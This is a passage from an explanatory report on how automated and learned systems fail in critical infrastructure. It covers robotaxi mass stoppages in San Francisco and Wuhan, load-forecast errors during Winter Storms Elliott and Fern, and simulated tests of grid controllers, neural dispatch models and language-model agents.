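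Removing the requests is a better remedy than hiring dozens of agents who would be idle most days. But the cars then lose a human check just when police may be directing traffic by hand, a situation that later led to one of Waymo's recalls. The change also helps only in a blackout. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but would not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

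### Stoppages with other causes

San Francisco's next mass stoppage happened without a power cut. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show. They blocked parking for hours, and the gridlock trapped other vehicles, including public shuttles. Waymo said extreme congestion had drained the batteries of some idling cars, and crews had to tow them away (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). The head of the firefighters' union gave a simpler explanation, saying that the cars often travel in a line and that if the first one can't determine how to proceed, the rest stop behind it.

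Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. The police suspected a "system failure", which could mean anything from a software fault to a lost connection, and reported no injuries.

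The Wuhan outage shows that stopping can be dangerous even for a single car. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some robotaxis halted in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and online videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. The fault apparently lay in Baidu's own system, whereas in San Francisco an outside event set off the stoppage and most cars eventually drove on.

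China reacted more forcefully than California had. In late April, Bloomberg News reported that the authorities had stopped issuing new autonomous vehicle licences, so companies could not add robotaxis or expand into more cities. The authorities had also suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan while they investigated, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*.

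### Rules for fleets instead of single cars

The same month, California adopted new rules, which the state's DMV describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies must also report when their cars become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet if public safety requires it. Some of the rules were to take effect in stages.

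The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute phone call, but answering the phone sooner doesn't move the car. The two-minute rule would have applied to the fire where the city's messages went unheeded, but a car trapped in gridlock can't leave even if the company tells it to immediately. Limits on fleet size come closer to addressing the underlying problem, because a single cause can stop more cars when the fleet is larger.

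San Francisco's agencies had asked for stricter requirements, under which each company would have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, consult the city on it and test it in joint exercises. The California Public Utilities Commission has yet to consider these requests in detail. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, deals with permits, airports and other administrative matters.

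Exercises seem particularly worthwhile for this kind of failure because it is much easier to trigger in a test than a rare driving error. Waymo could test whether its staff can handle 800 help requests arriving within ten minutes by sending them simulated requests at that rate on a quiet morning and measuring how long it takes them to answer the last one.

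## When demand forecasts failed in winter storms

A cold front strains a power grid much as the San Francisco blackout strained Waymo's staff, by causing many problems at once. Millions of heaters run at the same time, and the cold can also shut down the power plants that supply them. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, four large American grid operators under-forecast their peak demand by roughly 5 to 9%. These errors are the best documented failure of learned models in grid operations, although most of the evidence comes from the operators themselves. During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, two of the four over-forecast demand.

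### How a model turns weather into demand

A load forecasting model learns from a table with one row for each past hour. Each row lists what the operator could have known in advance, such as the expected temperature, the time of day and whether it was a holiday, along with the demand that followed. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the recorded demand across the whole table. To forecast tomorrow's demand, the operator enters the date and the weather forecast. The demand forecast can be wrong because the weather forecast was wrong, or because the model mispredicted how much electricity people would use in that weather.

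PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how the grid operator forecasts demand. Starting six days ahead, PJM receives hourly weather forecasts from three vendors for 28 weather stations. It averages them, giving more weight to the vendors that have performed better. Several models trained on three years of data then produce separate demand forecasts, and another weighted average combines these into one. The software updates the result every hour.

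Support staff make the final adjustments. Each day, they review the weather and each model's recent errors and known biases, then agree on the next day's forecast with the control room. For holidays, they also check how far the models missed on the same holiday in earlier years and correct for any repeated bias.

Blending works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of *K* models has a typical error of *σ*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. A simple average of the models then has a typical error of

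*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*K*)

Averaging forecasts from fourteen models with unrelated errors would reduce the typical error by almost three quarters. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it by only about 10%. Models trained on the same three years of data will probably all do badly in a freeze unlike any in those years, and averaging them does little to help.

### From a forecast to a set of power plants

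PJM commits plants in two main steps. Its day-ahead market, which takes offers until 11 am, schedules plants to meet the demand that utilities and traders have bid for, which can differ from PJM's own forecast. After 4:15 pm, PJM runs a second calculation that compares the scheduled plants with its forecast plus the reserves it needs. If the scheduled plants fall short, PJM commits more, keeping start-up costs as low as it can. It also relies on gas turbines that can start at short notice on the day.

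Those turbines can make up some of the difference if the forecast is too low. But the calculation relies on what plant owners tell PJM about their equipment and fuel. A plant listed as available counts toward the reserve even if its pipes are about to freeze.

### Why average error hides the worst days

Operators usually judge their forecasts by the mean absolute percentage error. For *n* forecasts, this is

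(100/*n*) × Σ |actual − forecast| / actual

The usual target for average forecast error is no more than 3%, according to S&P Global (2023). A hypothetical operator whose error is 1.5% on 363 days of the year and 7% on the other two would average 1.53%, well within the target, even if it nearly ran out of power on both bad days. A forecast that is 7% too high also counts the same as one that is 7% too low, though only the second can leave customers without electricity.

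Training a model to minimize average error causes a similar problem. Two exceptional days make up 48 of the roughly 26,000 hours in three years of data, so the model can fit them badly and still have a low average error.

Alison Silverstein, a consultant who once worked for federal and Texas regulators, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". She also said the industry had no standards for forecast accuracy. A spokesperson for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) said in 2023 that it had no open proceedings on the subject. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, must report even minor collisions individually.

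### Winter Storm Elliott

Elliott swept across the eastern two thirds of the United States just before Christmas. Demand forecasts failed at PJM and ERCOT, and also at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on the central plains, and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), whose territory stretches from the Canadian border to Louisiana.

| Operator and day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Shortfall (MW) | Error, as share of actual |
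|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | 5,883 | 8.0% |
| SPP, 22 December | – | 47,157 | – | about 9% |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | 5,883 | 5.6% |
| PJM, 23 December | 126,968 | 136,010 | 9,042 | 6.6% |
| PJM, 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | 9,390 | 7.2% |

The PJM figures come from PJM's July 2023 report, and the others come from S&P Global. The identical shortfalls at ERCOT and MISO appear to be a coincidence.

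Sources disagree about PJM's peak on 23 December. S&P Global reported roughly 140,500 MW, and *Winter Storm Elliott*, a set of slides by Bryson, Bielak and colleagues (2023), put demand more than 10% above the forecast. Both are early figures, and PJM's final report replaced them with 136,010 MW. The slides' total and the final one both add back the demand that customers cut at PJM's request, but the slides used an estimate of those cuts, which may explain part of the difference. PJM had expected cuts of about 4,300 MW that evening, but customer data later showed only about 1,100 MW.

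PJM explained that "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23". The temperature in parts of its region fell 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours, while the previous record was a drop of 22°F (12°C) in 2014. The training data ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and included nothing as cold. A short training period helps a model keep up with changes such as rooftop solar panels and new appliances, but this one left out the 2014 freeze, the closest precedent. The storm also arrived on a holiday weekend, when demand is normally low. Even the lowest demand on Christmas Eve was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

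SPP and MISO gave similar accounts. SPP lacked historical data on such extreme wind chill, and said that snow and ice that were predicted but did not come might also have lowered its models' forecasts. MISO found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those it expected on 23 December.

These failures are examples of distribution shift. New England's grid operator, by contrast, forecast the peak almost exactly. A spokesperson suggested that New Englanders rely less on electric heating and that their temperatures may have been closer to normal, which gave the software more relevant historical data.

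MISO's comparison used expected temperatures, so the warning was available before the storm. Software could make the same check every day and alert staff when the next day's expected weather lies outside the training data. The alert would give them a reason to add reserves, though it could not provide the correct forecast.

### Human and configuration errors

Human judgment apparently added to the models' errors. On 22 December, PJM's staff raised the next day's forecast from 124,600 to about 127,000 MW, which brought it closer to the true figure. On the 23rd, however, they apparently made the forecast for the 24th worse. Demand that morning was running below the forecast, and the forecasting team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again the next day, but the worst of the cold had yet to arrive. The forecast for the 24th fell from a preliminary 124,000 MW to 121,723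 MW, about 2,300 MW further from the actual peak.

PJM had over-forecast past holidays, and its staff had changed their methods to correct for it. Their judgement about the 23rd would have been reasonable in an ordinary year, but they, like the models, relied on past Christmases, which had been much warmer.

ERCOT's error was partly a configuration fault. On 6 December it began using an upgrade to its main forecasting software, made by Itron. According to an ERCOT spokesperson, the upgraded system counted the effect of holidays twice. If a holiday normally lowers demand by 5%, for example, subtracting that effect twice makes the forecast about 5% too low, even before any error from the weather.

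ERCOT discovered the problem in the days before Winter Storm Elliott. Itron's Frank Monforte denied that the software was at fault, saying that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the changes thoroughly and had used other forecasts during the storm. ERCOT's backup system, from General Electric, could use only one weather provider. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, said the backup system's errors were higher than the Itron models' would have been.

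If Monforte is right, the double-counting did its damage indirectly, by forcing ERCOT to use a weaker backup. ERCOT also said the cold was more severe and arrived faster than national weather models had predicted, so it is impossible to say how much of the 8% error came from the upgrade. The double-counting was an ordinary software problem, and a test on data from a previous December would probably have revealed it. ERCOT says it has since fixed the problem.

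S&P Global reports that Itron's software forecasts about 65% of peak demand across North America's nine grid operators, so a fault like this could also distort forecasts for several neighbouring operators on the same day, just when each expects to import power from the others. Nothing suggests that the other operators had the same problem in 2022.

### How much the bad forecast mattered

For 23 December, PJM had called about 155,750 MW of capacity, according to Bryson and colleagues. (The July report revised this to roughly 158,000 MW.) PJM forecast demand of about 127,000 MW, so it expected to have almost 29,000 MW to spare. Actual demand was 9,000 MW higher than forecast, which would still have left nearly 20,000 MW.

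About 12,000 MW of generating capacity was already out of service early on Friday the 23rd, and about 34,500 MW was out by that night. The additional 22,500 MW of outages turned the remaining surplus into a deficit of nearly 3,000 MW. On this rough calculation, the forecast error accounts for just under 30% of the unexpected gap and the additional outages for the rest. PJM got through the evening by running plants above their normal limits, paying customers to use less, cutting exports and borrowing reserves from its neighbours.

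Outages were worse on Saturday morning, peaking at 7 am at just over 46,000 MW, which was nearly a quarter of PJM's generating fleet and about five times the forecast error. Gas plants made up about 70% of the lost capacity. Most of these plants had equipment trouble, probably caused by the cold, and others could not get fuel. PJM had less than an hour's notice, or none, for 92% of the outages.

Even a perfect forecast would only have given PJM time to prepare more plants, and few were left to prepare. On Friday evening, PJM had about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants that it could no longer bring online in time, and another 1,700 MW under maintenance that it could have recalled with 72 hours' notice. Some of those plants might have failed too.

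A higher forecast could also have helped by prompting PJM to schedule gas plants earlier, so that their owners bought fuel before the holiday weekend. Fuel supply problems accounted for about 11,000 MW of the outages at Saturday's peak. The forecast error may therefore have contributed to some of the outages, but not to those caused by frozen equipment.

PJM nearly had to cut off customers. Further south, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and utilities in the Carolinas and Kentucky did shed load, and Duke Energy's conventional software for managing the outages malfunctioned. FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) reports 5,400 MW of load shedding in total during Elliott, with 90,500 MW of generation unavailable. Frozen and unfuelled plants were clearly the main cause. When FERC (2023) announced the final investigation report, NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, called the loss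 of generation to freezing and fuel problems "unprecedented".

Forecast errors could still have determined whether customers lost power in some places. One operator in the Carolinas region under-forecast its peak demand by 10%, and TVA under-forecast its own by about 4%. Even a small error can have this effect when outages have already used up the reserves.

### What operators changed

After Winter Storm Elliott, many operators gave their models more information. According to FERC and NERC, one operator in the Southeast added wind speed to its models, ERCOT began using four weather models, and New England expanded its forecasts of individual zones. TVA had its short-term and long-term forecasting teams work together more closely. PJM adopted a "risk-based approach", which made some of its forecasts deliberately cautious. Operators also scheduled plants earlier, often before a long weekend,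 so that owners had time to buy gas.

In January 2025, a series of Arctic storms brought record winter demand to several regions. Every operator in the review forecast its peak to within 3%. The operator in the Carolinas that had missed by 10% during Elliott missed by less than 0.5%.

However, the storms of 2025 were an easier test. In the region that includes much of PJM's territory, temperatures fell by an average of about 18°F in 12 hours during the sharpest of them, compared with 37°F during Elliott. Operators' forecasts were also less accurate away from the peak. The largest under-forecast was 9.2%, still less than the worst errors in Elliott (12.5%) and in the storms of January 2024 (14%). The southeastern operator that had added wind speed to its models gave most of the credit to its staff's experience.

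### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern brought snow, ice and more than a week of severe cold in January 2026. On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of 147,347 MW for the morning of the 27th, which would have broken its winter record. Demand during the event peaked at 140,049 MW, on 29 January, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), so the forecast was at least 7,298 MW too high, or about 5%. PJM made this forecast five days ahead, so its error is not directly comparable with the day-ahead errors in Elliott.

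Natural gas for the weekend trades in a single block, so PJM had to decide by 9 am on Friday 23 January which gas plants it would need until Tuesday morning.

The main cause of the error was the weather forecast. Allowing for wind, temperatures on 27 January were 6°F higher than forecast five days earlier. PJM had estimated that being 2°F colder than on the previous record day would add about 2,000 MW to demand. If each degree changes demand by roughly 1,000 MW, the 6°F miss accounts for about 6,000 MW of the error, and the demand models caused little of it. The weather forecasts remained too cold throughout the week, even those made one day ahead.

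Closed schools and offices also lowered demand. PJM must publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 pm, but schools typically announce closures between 10 pm and 5 am, shortly before the morning peak. PJM has no central source for information on closures. It says remote work has made them more common.

ERCOT also over-forecast demand and gave similar reasons. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes the error to cloud cover, which kept parts of Texas slightly warmer than expected, and to widespread closures, which reduced daytime demand. It gives no figure for the error.

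### What over-forecasting costs

An operator that expects too much demand pays for plants it doesn't need. When market prices don't cover a plant's cost of running as instructed, a payment called uplift makes up the difference. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis for PJM's independent market monitor, puts uplift at $805 million over ten days, or about $27 for each megawatt-hour of demand. The average real-time price of electricity was $290 per megawatt-hour.

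The forecast accounted for only part of the $805 million. Gas prices were extremely high, and PJM had also scheduled plants early because it doubted that they could start in the cold or get fuel. Romero Luna credits PJM's caution since Elliott with cutting fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the peak of that storm to about 1,600 MW in Fern. (PJM's figure for Elliott is somewhat higher.) Some of the money therefore paid for protection against such outages.

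Over-forecasting can also waste scarce fuel, because oil burned to meet demand that never appears is unavailable for a later peak. During Winter Storm Fern, PJM was so concerned about oil supplies that it held about 5,000 MW of oil-fired turbines in reserve for emergencies.

Still, running short is usually far more expensive than having too much. If each unneeded megawatt-hour costs *o* and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs *u*, the cheapest plan is to prepare enough capacity that demand exceeds it with probability

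*o* / (*o* + *u*)

With hypothetical costs of $100 and $10,000, that probability is about 1%. An operator should then prepare for a level of demand that it expects to be exceeded on only one such day in a hundred, and accept that it will usually prepare for too much. New York's grid operator uses a 1% threshold in its seasonal planning for extreme cold. PJM's overestimate of demand in Fern was costly, but by this reasoning an underestimate would have been worse.

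### Using machine learning to set reserves

To plan this way, an operator needs to know how wrong its forecast could be. Traditional reserve rules use either a fixed amount, such as the output of the largest plant, or the average outage rate from past winters. During Elliott, PJM allowed for extra outages in the cold, but recent experience suggested a rate of 5 to 10%, and the actual rate reached 24%.

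MISO now uses a model to set some of its reserves. According to FERC and NERC, a "newly developed uncertainty forecast model" helped it raise its short-term reserve requirement in January 2025 without declaring an emergency. It appears to be a machine learning model, although FERC and NERC don't call it one. Such models generally learn how large forecast errors were on past days in different conditions, such as high winds or rapid cooling, and then predict a range instead of a single figure. The operator can hold more reserves when the range is wide and save money by holding fewer when it is narrow.

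A learned model used to set reserves has more influence than an ordinary load forecast, because its output helps determine how much spare capacity is available when other predictions fail. Like the load forecasts, it has few extreme days to learn from. Three winters contain about 270 days, so the worst 1% is fewer than three days, too few to learn reliably how bad an extreme day can be. A model trained on mild winters could predict a narrow range just before a storm like Elliott. A sensible precaution is to let the model raise reserves above a fixed minimum but never lower them below it.

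MISO (2025) told its board that it was still improving its Operational Risk Model, which it planned to use that winter to prepare for difficult conditions. On 24 January 2026, early in Winter Storm Fern, it had to buy up to 3,000 MW of emergency power from PJM. The purchase doesn't prove that its models failed, because plant breakdowns can cause shortages even when the risk was estimated well. Across the country, operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts during Fern, according to Power Magazine, and Robb called the storm "a near-miss event". In September 2026, FERC praised the grid's performance that winter but listed load forecasting among the areas for improvement.

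For the winter of 2026–27, PJM (2026) forecasts a record peak of about 147,500 MW, plus 3,200 MW of exports, and expects to have 182,426 MW of capacity. That leaves a margin of nearly 32,000 MW for outages and forecasting errors, slightly more than PJM thought it had on the first day of Elliott.

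## How learned controllers and AI agents perform in simulated grids

Almost all the evidence on AI that chooses actions for a power grid comes from simulation, because few grid operators let such software act on its own. One confirmed field deployment is GridOptions, which a transmission operator was using in its control room by April 2025, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). It offers staff several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and they decide whether to carry one out. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) judged that language model agents for power engineering were still almost entirely experimental.

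Researchers have tested AI in simulated grids on switching power lines, calculating the cheapest safe output for each power plant, and running engineering studies that specialists normally do.

### Choosing switching actions

An operator can often relieve an overloaded line without changing any plant's output. Inside a substation, lines, generators and customers connect to metal bars called busbars. Moving some of the lines to a second busbar changes the paths the current can take and can shift power onto lines with spare capacity. This is usually cheaper than paying plants to change their output, but the number of possible combinations is very large. Even a test grid with 14 substations offers about 400 single actions, and an operator may need several in a row.

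In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The French grid operator RTE and its partners created the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions to compare controllers, many of them trained this way. A controller must keep a simulated grid running while demand, wind and sunshine change and lines fail. In the 2026 edition, a line that stays overloaded for more than three five-minute steps disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. The scenario ends early if the grid collapses.

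In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for chess and Go, which simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one. They tested it on the 14-substation grid in about 100 four-week scenarios not used in training. The best version kept the grid running for 98.4% of the available time on average, compared with 91.8% for the best controller without this look-ahead and 10.5% for doing nothing. One simple learned controller did worse than doing nothing, keeping the grid running for only 1.1% of the time.

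The 98.4% figure averages the best results from four training runs, which makes the method look better than it is. It also measures the share of time survived, not the share of scenarios completed. If failures came halfway through a scenario on average, about 3% of scenarios ended in collapse, or one collapse in roughly two and a half years of simulated operation. No real operator could accept that rate, even though the scenarios are deliberately hard and the grid lasts only about three days in them if nobody intervenes.

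Much of the success came from the search rather than from what the software had learned. A version that searched without learned guidance survived almost as long as a guided one, after less training. The choice of reward also mattered. Rewarding the controller only for each step it survived produced the 98.4%, while a reward that also covered costs and spare capacity produced about 56%. Zetto and colleagues concluded that pure reinforcement learning is not enough to run a grid.

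*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with no learned decision rule that was entered in the 2026 competition. It uses conventional approximations to pick promising actions, then simulates each one ten minutes ahead. On a grid with 118 buses (the points where lines, plants and customers connect) and 186 lines, it completed 189 of 208 one-week scenarios and ranked among the top five entries. The team also tried learned components in three places, but none gave a detectable benefit, and one that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. The team notes that other learned models might do better. The controller's success rate would not apply to a real grid, because it depended partly on a rule specific to the benchmark.

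In the team's own 764 test scenarios, the controller failed 58 times. In 51 of these, the simulator could not compute a workable state for the grid, and in the other seven the plants could not adjust their output as required. The tests also showed that simulating an action first can help. A conventional optimiser acting alone completed 70 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. The full controller simulated the same optimiser's proposals before using them, and including the optimiser raised its completions from 631 to 706.

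*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites a 2022 assessment that AI methods for switching still failed in a significant fraction of scenarios. The best results have improved since then, but a strong entry in 2026 failed in about one of every eleven simulated weeks.

### Approximating the dispatch calculation

Dispatch software looks for the cheapest output from each plant that meets demand without overloading a line or pushing voltages out of range. Engineers call the full version of this problem AC optimal power flow. Its equations are nonlinear, so a conventional solver reaches the answer in many small steps, which can take several seconds on a large grid. A neural network trained on thousands of solved cases can estimate the answer in one pass. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that one type of neural network was at least 6,780 times faster than a solver, with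 costs close to the optimum and only minor violations of the grid's limits on average.

A dispatch can have a near-optimal cost and still be unusable. Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested GridSFM, an open model from Microsoft, on synthetic grids modelled on Texas (2,000 buses) and South Carolina (500 buses). They ran 500 scenarios on each grid, with varied demand, outages and reduced line limits. They also tuned the model on up to 1,000 solved examples from the same grid.

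| Examples used for tuning | Texas: median cost gap | Texas: cases with an overload | South Carolina: median cost gap | South Carolina: cases with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 100% | 46.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 99.8% | 4.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 24.1% | 8.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 17.9% | 1.1% | 100% |

The Texas version of GridSFM that came closest to the optimal cost overloaded at least one line in almost a quarter of cases. It also left supply and demand unbalanced at individual buses, with a typical worst error of 89 MW. In South Carolina, even the version tuned on 1,000 examples typically overloaded 32 lines or transformers at once. GridSFM also estimates whether a scenario has any safe solution, but at the standard threshold no Texas version flagged either of the two scenarios that the main conventional solvers had failed to solve.

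Every prediction therefore still needed a solver to turn it into a usable dispatch. Starting the solver from the model's answer can speed it up, but the gain was small. The most heavily tuned model's answer made the solver 1.55 times faster on the South Carolina grid and 1.12 times faster on the Texas grid. Starting from a simple linear approximation, which engineers have used for decades, made it 1.48 and 1.17 times faster.

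In *ML-OPF-Bench* by Liu, He and colleagues (2026), the top-ranked neural network for a 118-bus grid had an average error in plant output of 0.3% under ordinary conditions, but 87% when the grid was heavily loaded and congested. This is another example of distribution shift, and it occurs in the conditions where a dispatch error is most dangerous. The grid stayed within its limits mostly because of conventional corrections applied after the prediction, not because of the learned models.

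The strictest tests can exaggerate the problem. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) reports that no prediction met its tolerances, but the tolerance for power was about 100 watts, and an error of that size would not endanger a transmission grid. The overloads in GridSFM's predictions are more serious because the researchers counted a line as overloaded only when it exceeded its limit by more than 0.1%.

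### How a power flow check catches an overload

Take a hypothetical grid with power plants at A and B, a city at C that uses 300 MW, and three identical lines joining the three points. Plant A charges $30 per megawatt-hour and plant B charges $33. The line from A to C can carry 160 MW, and the other two have ample room. The route from A to C through B is twice as long as the direct line, so two thirds of A's power takes the direct line and one third takes the detour. In the same way, one third of B's power reaches the city through A. The line from A to C therefore carries

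(2/3) × A's output + (1/3) × B's output

The cheapest safe dispatch is 180 MW from A and 120 MW from B, which loads this line to exactly 160 MW.

Suppose a neural network learns to approximate this calculation. In 99 of 100 test cases, its figure for plant A is off by 1 MW and the line has spare capacity. In the remaining case, the one above, it gives 204 MW for A and 96 MW for B. Its average error over the 100 cases is only 1.23 MW. The 204/96 split meets the city's demand exactly, but it costs 0.8% less than the true optimum only because it breaks a limit.

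A conventional power flow check calculates the flow on each line from the proposed outputs and the physics of the network. Here it gives 136 + 32 = 168 MW on the line from A to C, which is 5% over the limit, so the software rejects the proposal. Each megawatt of output moved from A to B lowers the flow by a third of a megawatt, so removing the 8 MW overload means moving 24 MW, which restores the safe dispatch. The check is much quicker than the full optimisation because it evaluates one proposal instead of searching for the best.

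But the check can fail if its data or its model of the network is wrong. Suppose a crew has taken the line between A and B out of service, but the operator's records still show it as connected. The check calculates a flow of 160 MW on the direct line and approves the dispatch. With the other line out, all 180 MW from plant A has to take the direct line, which overloads it by 12.5%. A wrong figure for the line's limit could also lead the check to approve an overload. The neural network would probably use the same faulty records as the check, so both would fail together.

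A milder version of this happened in the 2026 competition. Krame Kadurha and colleagues used figures for how a change at one point in the grid affects the flow on each line. On the competition's platform, these figures still reflected the grid's original layout after their controller had switched lines. The controller also simulated candidate actions more fully, which gave it another chance to reject bad ones.

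Even accurate records leave out some risks. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) lists grid stability and random variation in demand, generation and outages among the details that matter in real switching but make the calculation harder. Its method produces several different plans, which staff or a more detailed simulator can compare.

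### Language model agents that run grid studies

A language model can also act as an agent that operates engineering software, calling a simulator in response to a request and interpreting the output to choose the next step. It is much more accurate when the simulator does the calculations. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, gave three models the data for a 118-bus grid and asked them to calculate the power flows without a solver. The average error per line was 99 MW for GPT-5.5, 68 MW for Claude Opus 4.7 and 54 MW for GPT-5.4. When the models could call a conventional solver, the error fell below 0.003 MW for all three.

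The same team built GridDebugAgent to repair grids with overloads, bad voltages or no workable power flow. It proposes a change, such as adjusting a plant or cutting some load, then reruns the power flow and tries again if problems remain. The team tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 13 scenarios on each of three networks.

| Network | Scenarios fully repaired | Violations before | Violations after |
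|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 48 | 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 128 | 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 321 | 162 |

When GPT-4o had to propose a single repair without a simulator, it fixed only three of the 39 scenarios. The full agent needed many more steps on larger networks and often reached its limit of 50 rounds. Newer models would probably do better, but the agent's difficulty with larger networks is worrying because real transmission grids have thousands of buses.

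The N-1 rule covers the loss of one component, but engineers also want to know which double failures would be worst. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on finding them. The test grid had 39 buses and a combined 46 lines and transformers, which makes 1,035 possible pairs of failures. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and had to report the 20 most severe. The team repeated this for eight variants of the grid.

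GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst cases on average, with large differences between variants. A simple script that tried the most heavily loaded lines first found 52%. The agents had a tool that apparently produced the same ranking, so GPT-5.5 probably did worse than the script because it chose a worse search strategy. Three models running on local hardware reported between 1% and 8%, no better than picking pairs at random. One of them, Command-R, found some severe cases but usually failed to submit a report. Another, Mistral-Nemo, used only about a third of its simulations. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by adjusting the power plants, although they had a tool for it.

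Agents did better on narrower tasks with clear steps. In *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* by Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), an agent had to repair a computer model of a solar plant. The model had failed all eight quality tests because its controls reacted too strongly. The agent could change only four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each succeeded in all ten runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

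A second task was to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and test possible remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every run, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed 90%, and Haiku 4.5 completed 70%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, completed none. When Haiku and Qwen failed, it was usually while operating the simulation software, not while judging which short circuits were severe.

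These success rates come from repeated runs on a single case. Even if the runs were independent, ten successes in ten runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The runs are also weak evidence of how the agents would handle a different solar plant or set of faults.

Trashchenkov's benchmark is broader, with 41 kinds of task, though each is small. An agent running GPT-5.5 produced a valid answer in 40 of 41 public cases and in all 41 newly generated ones. Cheaper models made errors that would matter in practice, such as calculating a fault current a thousand times too small. The benchmark's checking program was also wrong in one case, where three agents located a fault correctly but the program expected a different location. Its self-tests did not reveal the error because the same faulty code had produced the reference answers.

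### What simulated success shows about real operation

Failure in simulation is a much stronger reason to keep a tool off a real grid than success is to trust it there. Even if a controller had completed all 208 one-week scenarios in the 2026 competition, its true failure rate could still be 1.4% a week, or about one collapse every 16 months, by the 3/*n* rule that applies to Waymo's school bus encounters. That calculation assumes that real weeks resemble the simulated ones.

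The most damaging weeks on a real grid probably don't resemble the simulated ones. The competition's unannounced outages came from a list of 22 lines, whereas Winter Storm Elliott combined mass power plant failures with a large forecasting error. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence of how a controller will perform in such weeks, as it is for load forecasts. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about autonomous AI systems in general in *Assured Autonomy*.

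Controllers tested in simulation also get better information than they would in a real grid. Their readings come from the same simulator that computes the outcome, while a real control room has faulty sensors, outdated line limits and wrongly recorded switch positions. Researchers could add such errors to their scenarios, and a controller that coped with them would deserve more confidence than one that scored slightly higher on perfect data.

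None of these experiments included a human operator who had to approve the software's proposals. After months of good advice from a tool, staff may check it less carefully, as drivers did with Autopilot. Offering several plans, as GridOptions does, may keep them more involved than a single recommendation would, but it does not protect against a wrong record that affects every plan. A grid operator could test how a tool performs with bad records and on unusual days by running it on live data without acting on its suggestions. Such a trial would reveal little about over-reliance, because staff start to depend on a tool only once they use it.

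## Blackouts caused by ordinary software and automation

Grid operators relied on conventional automation long before anyone tested learned models in a control room, and that automation has contributed to some very large blackouts. It is fairer to compare AI with this record than with perfection, because a learned component usually replaces or joins conventional software that also has faults.

### Ohio, August 2003: the alarms stop

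On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some areas went without electricity for four days, and cost estimates for the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The following account comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

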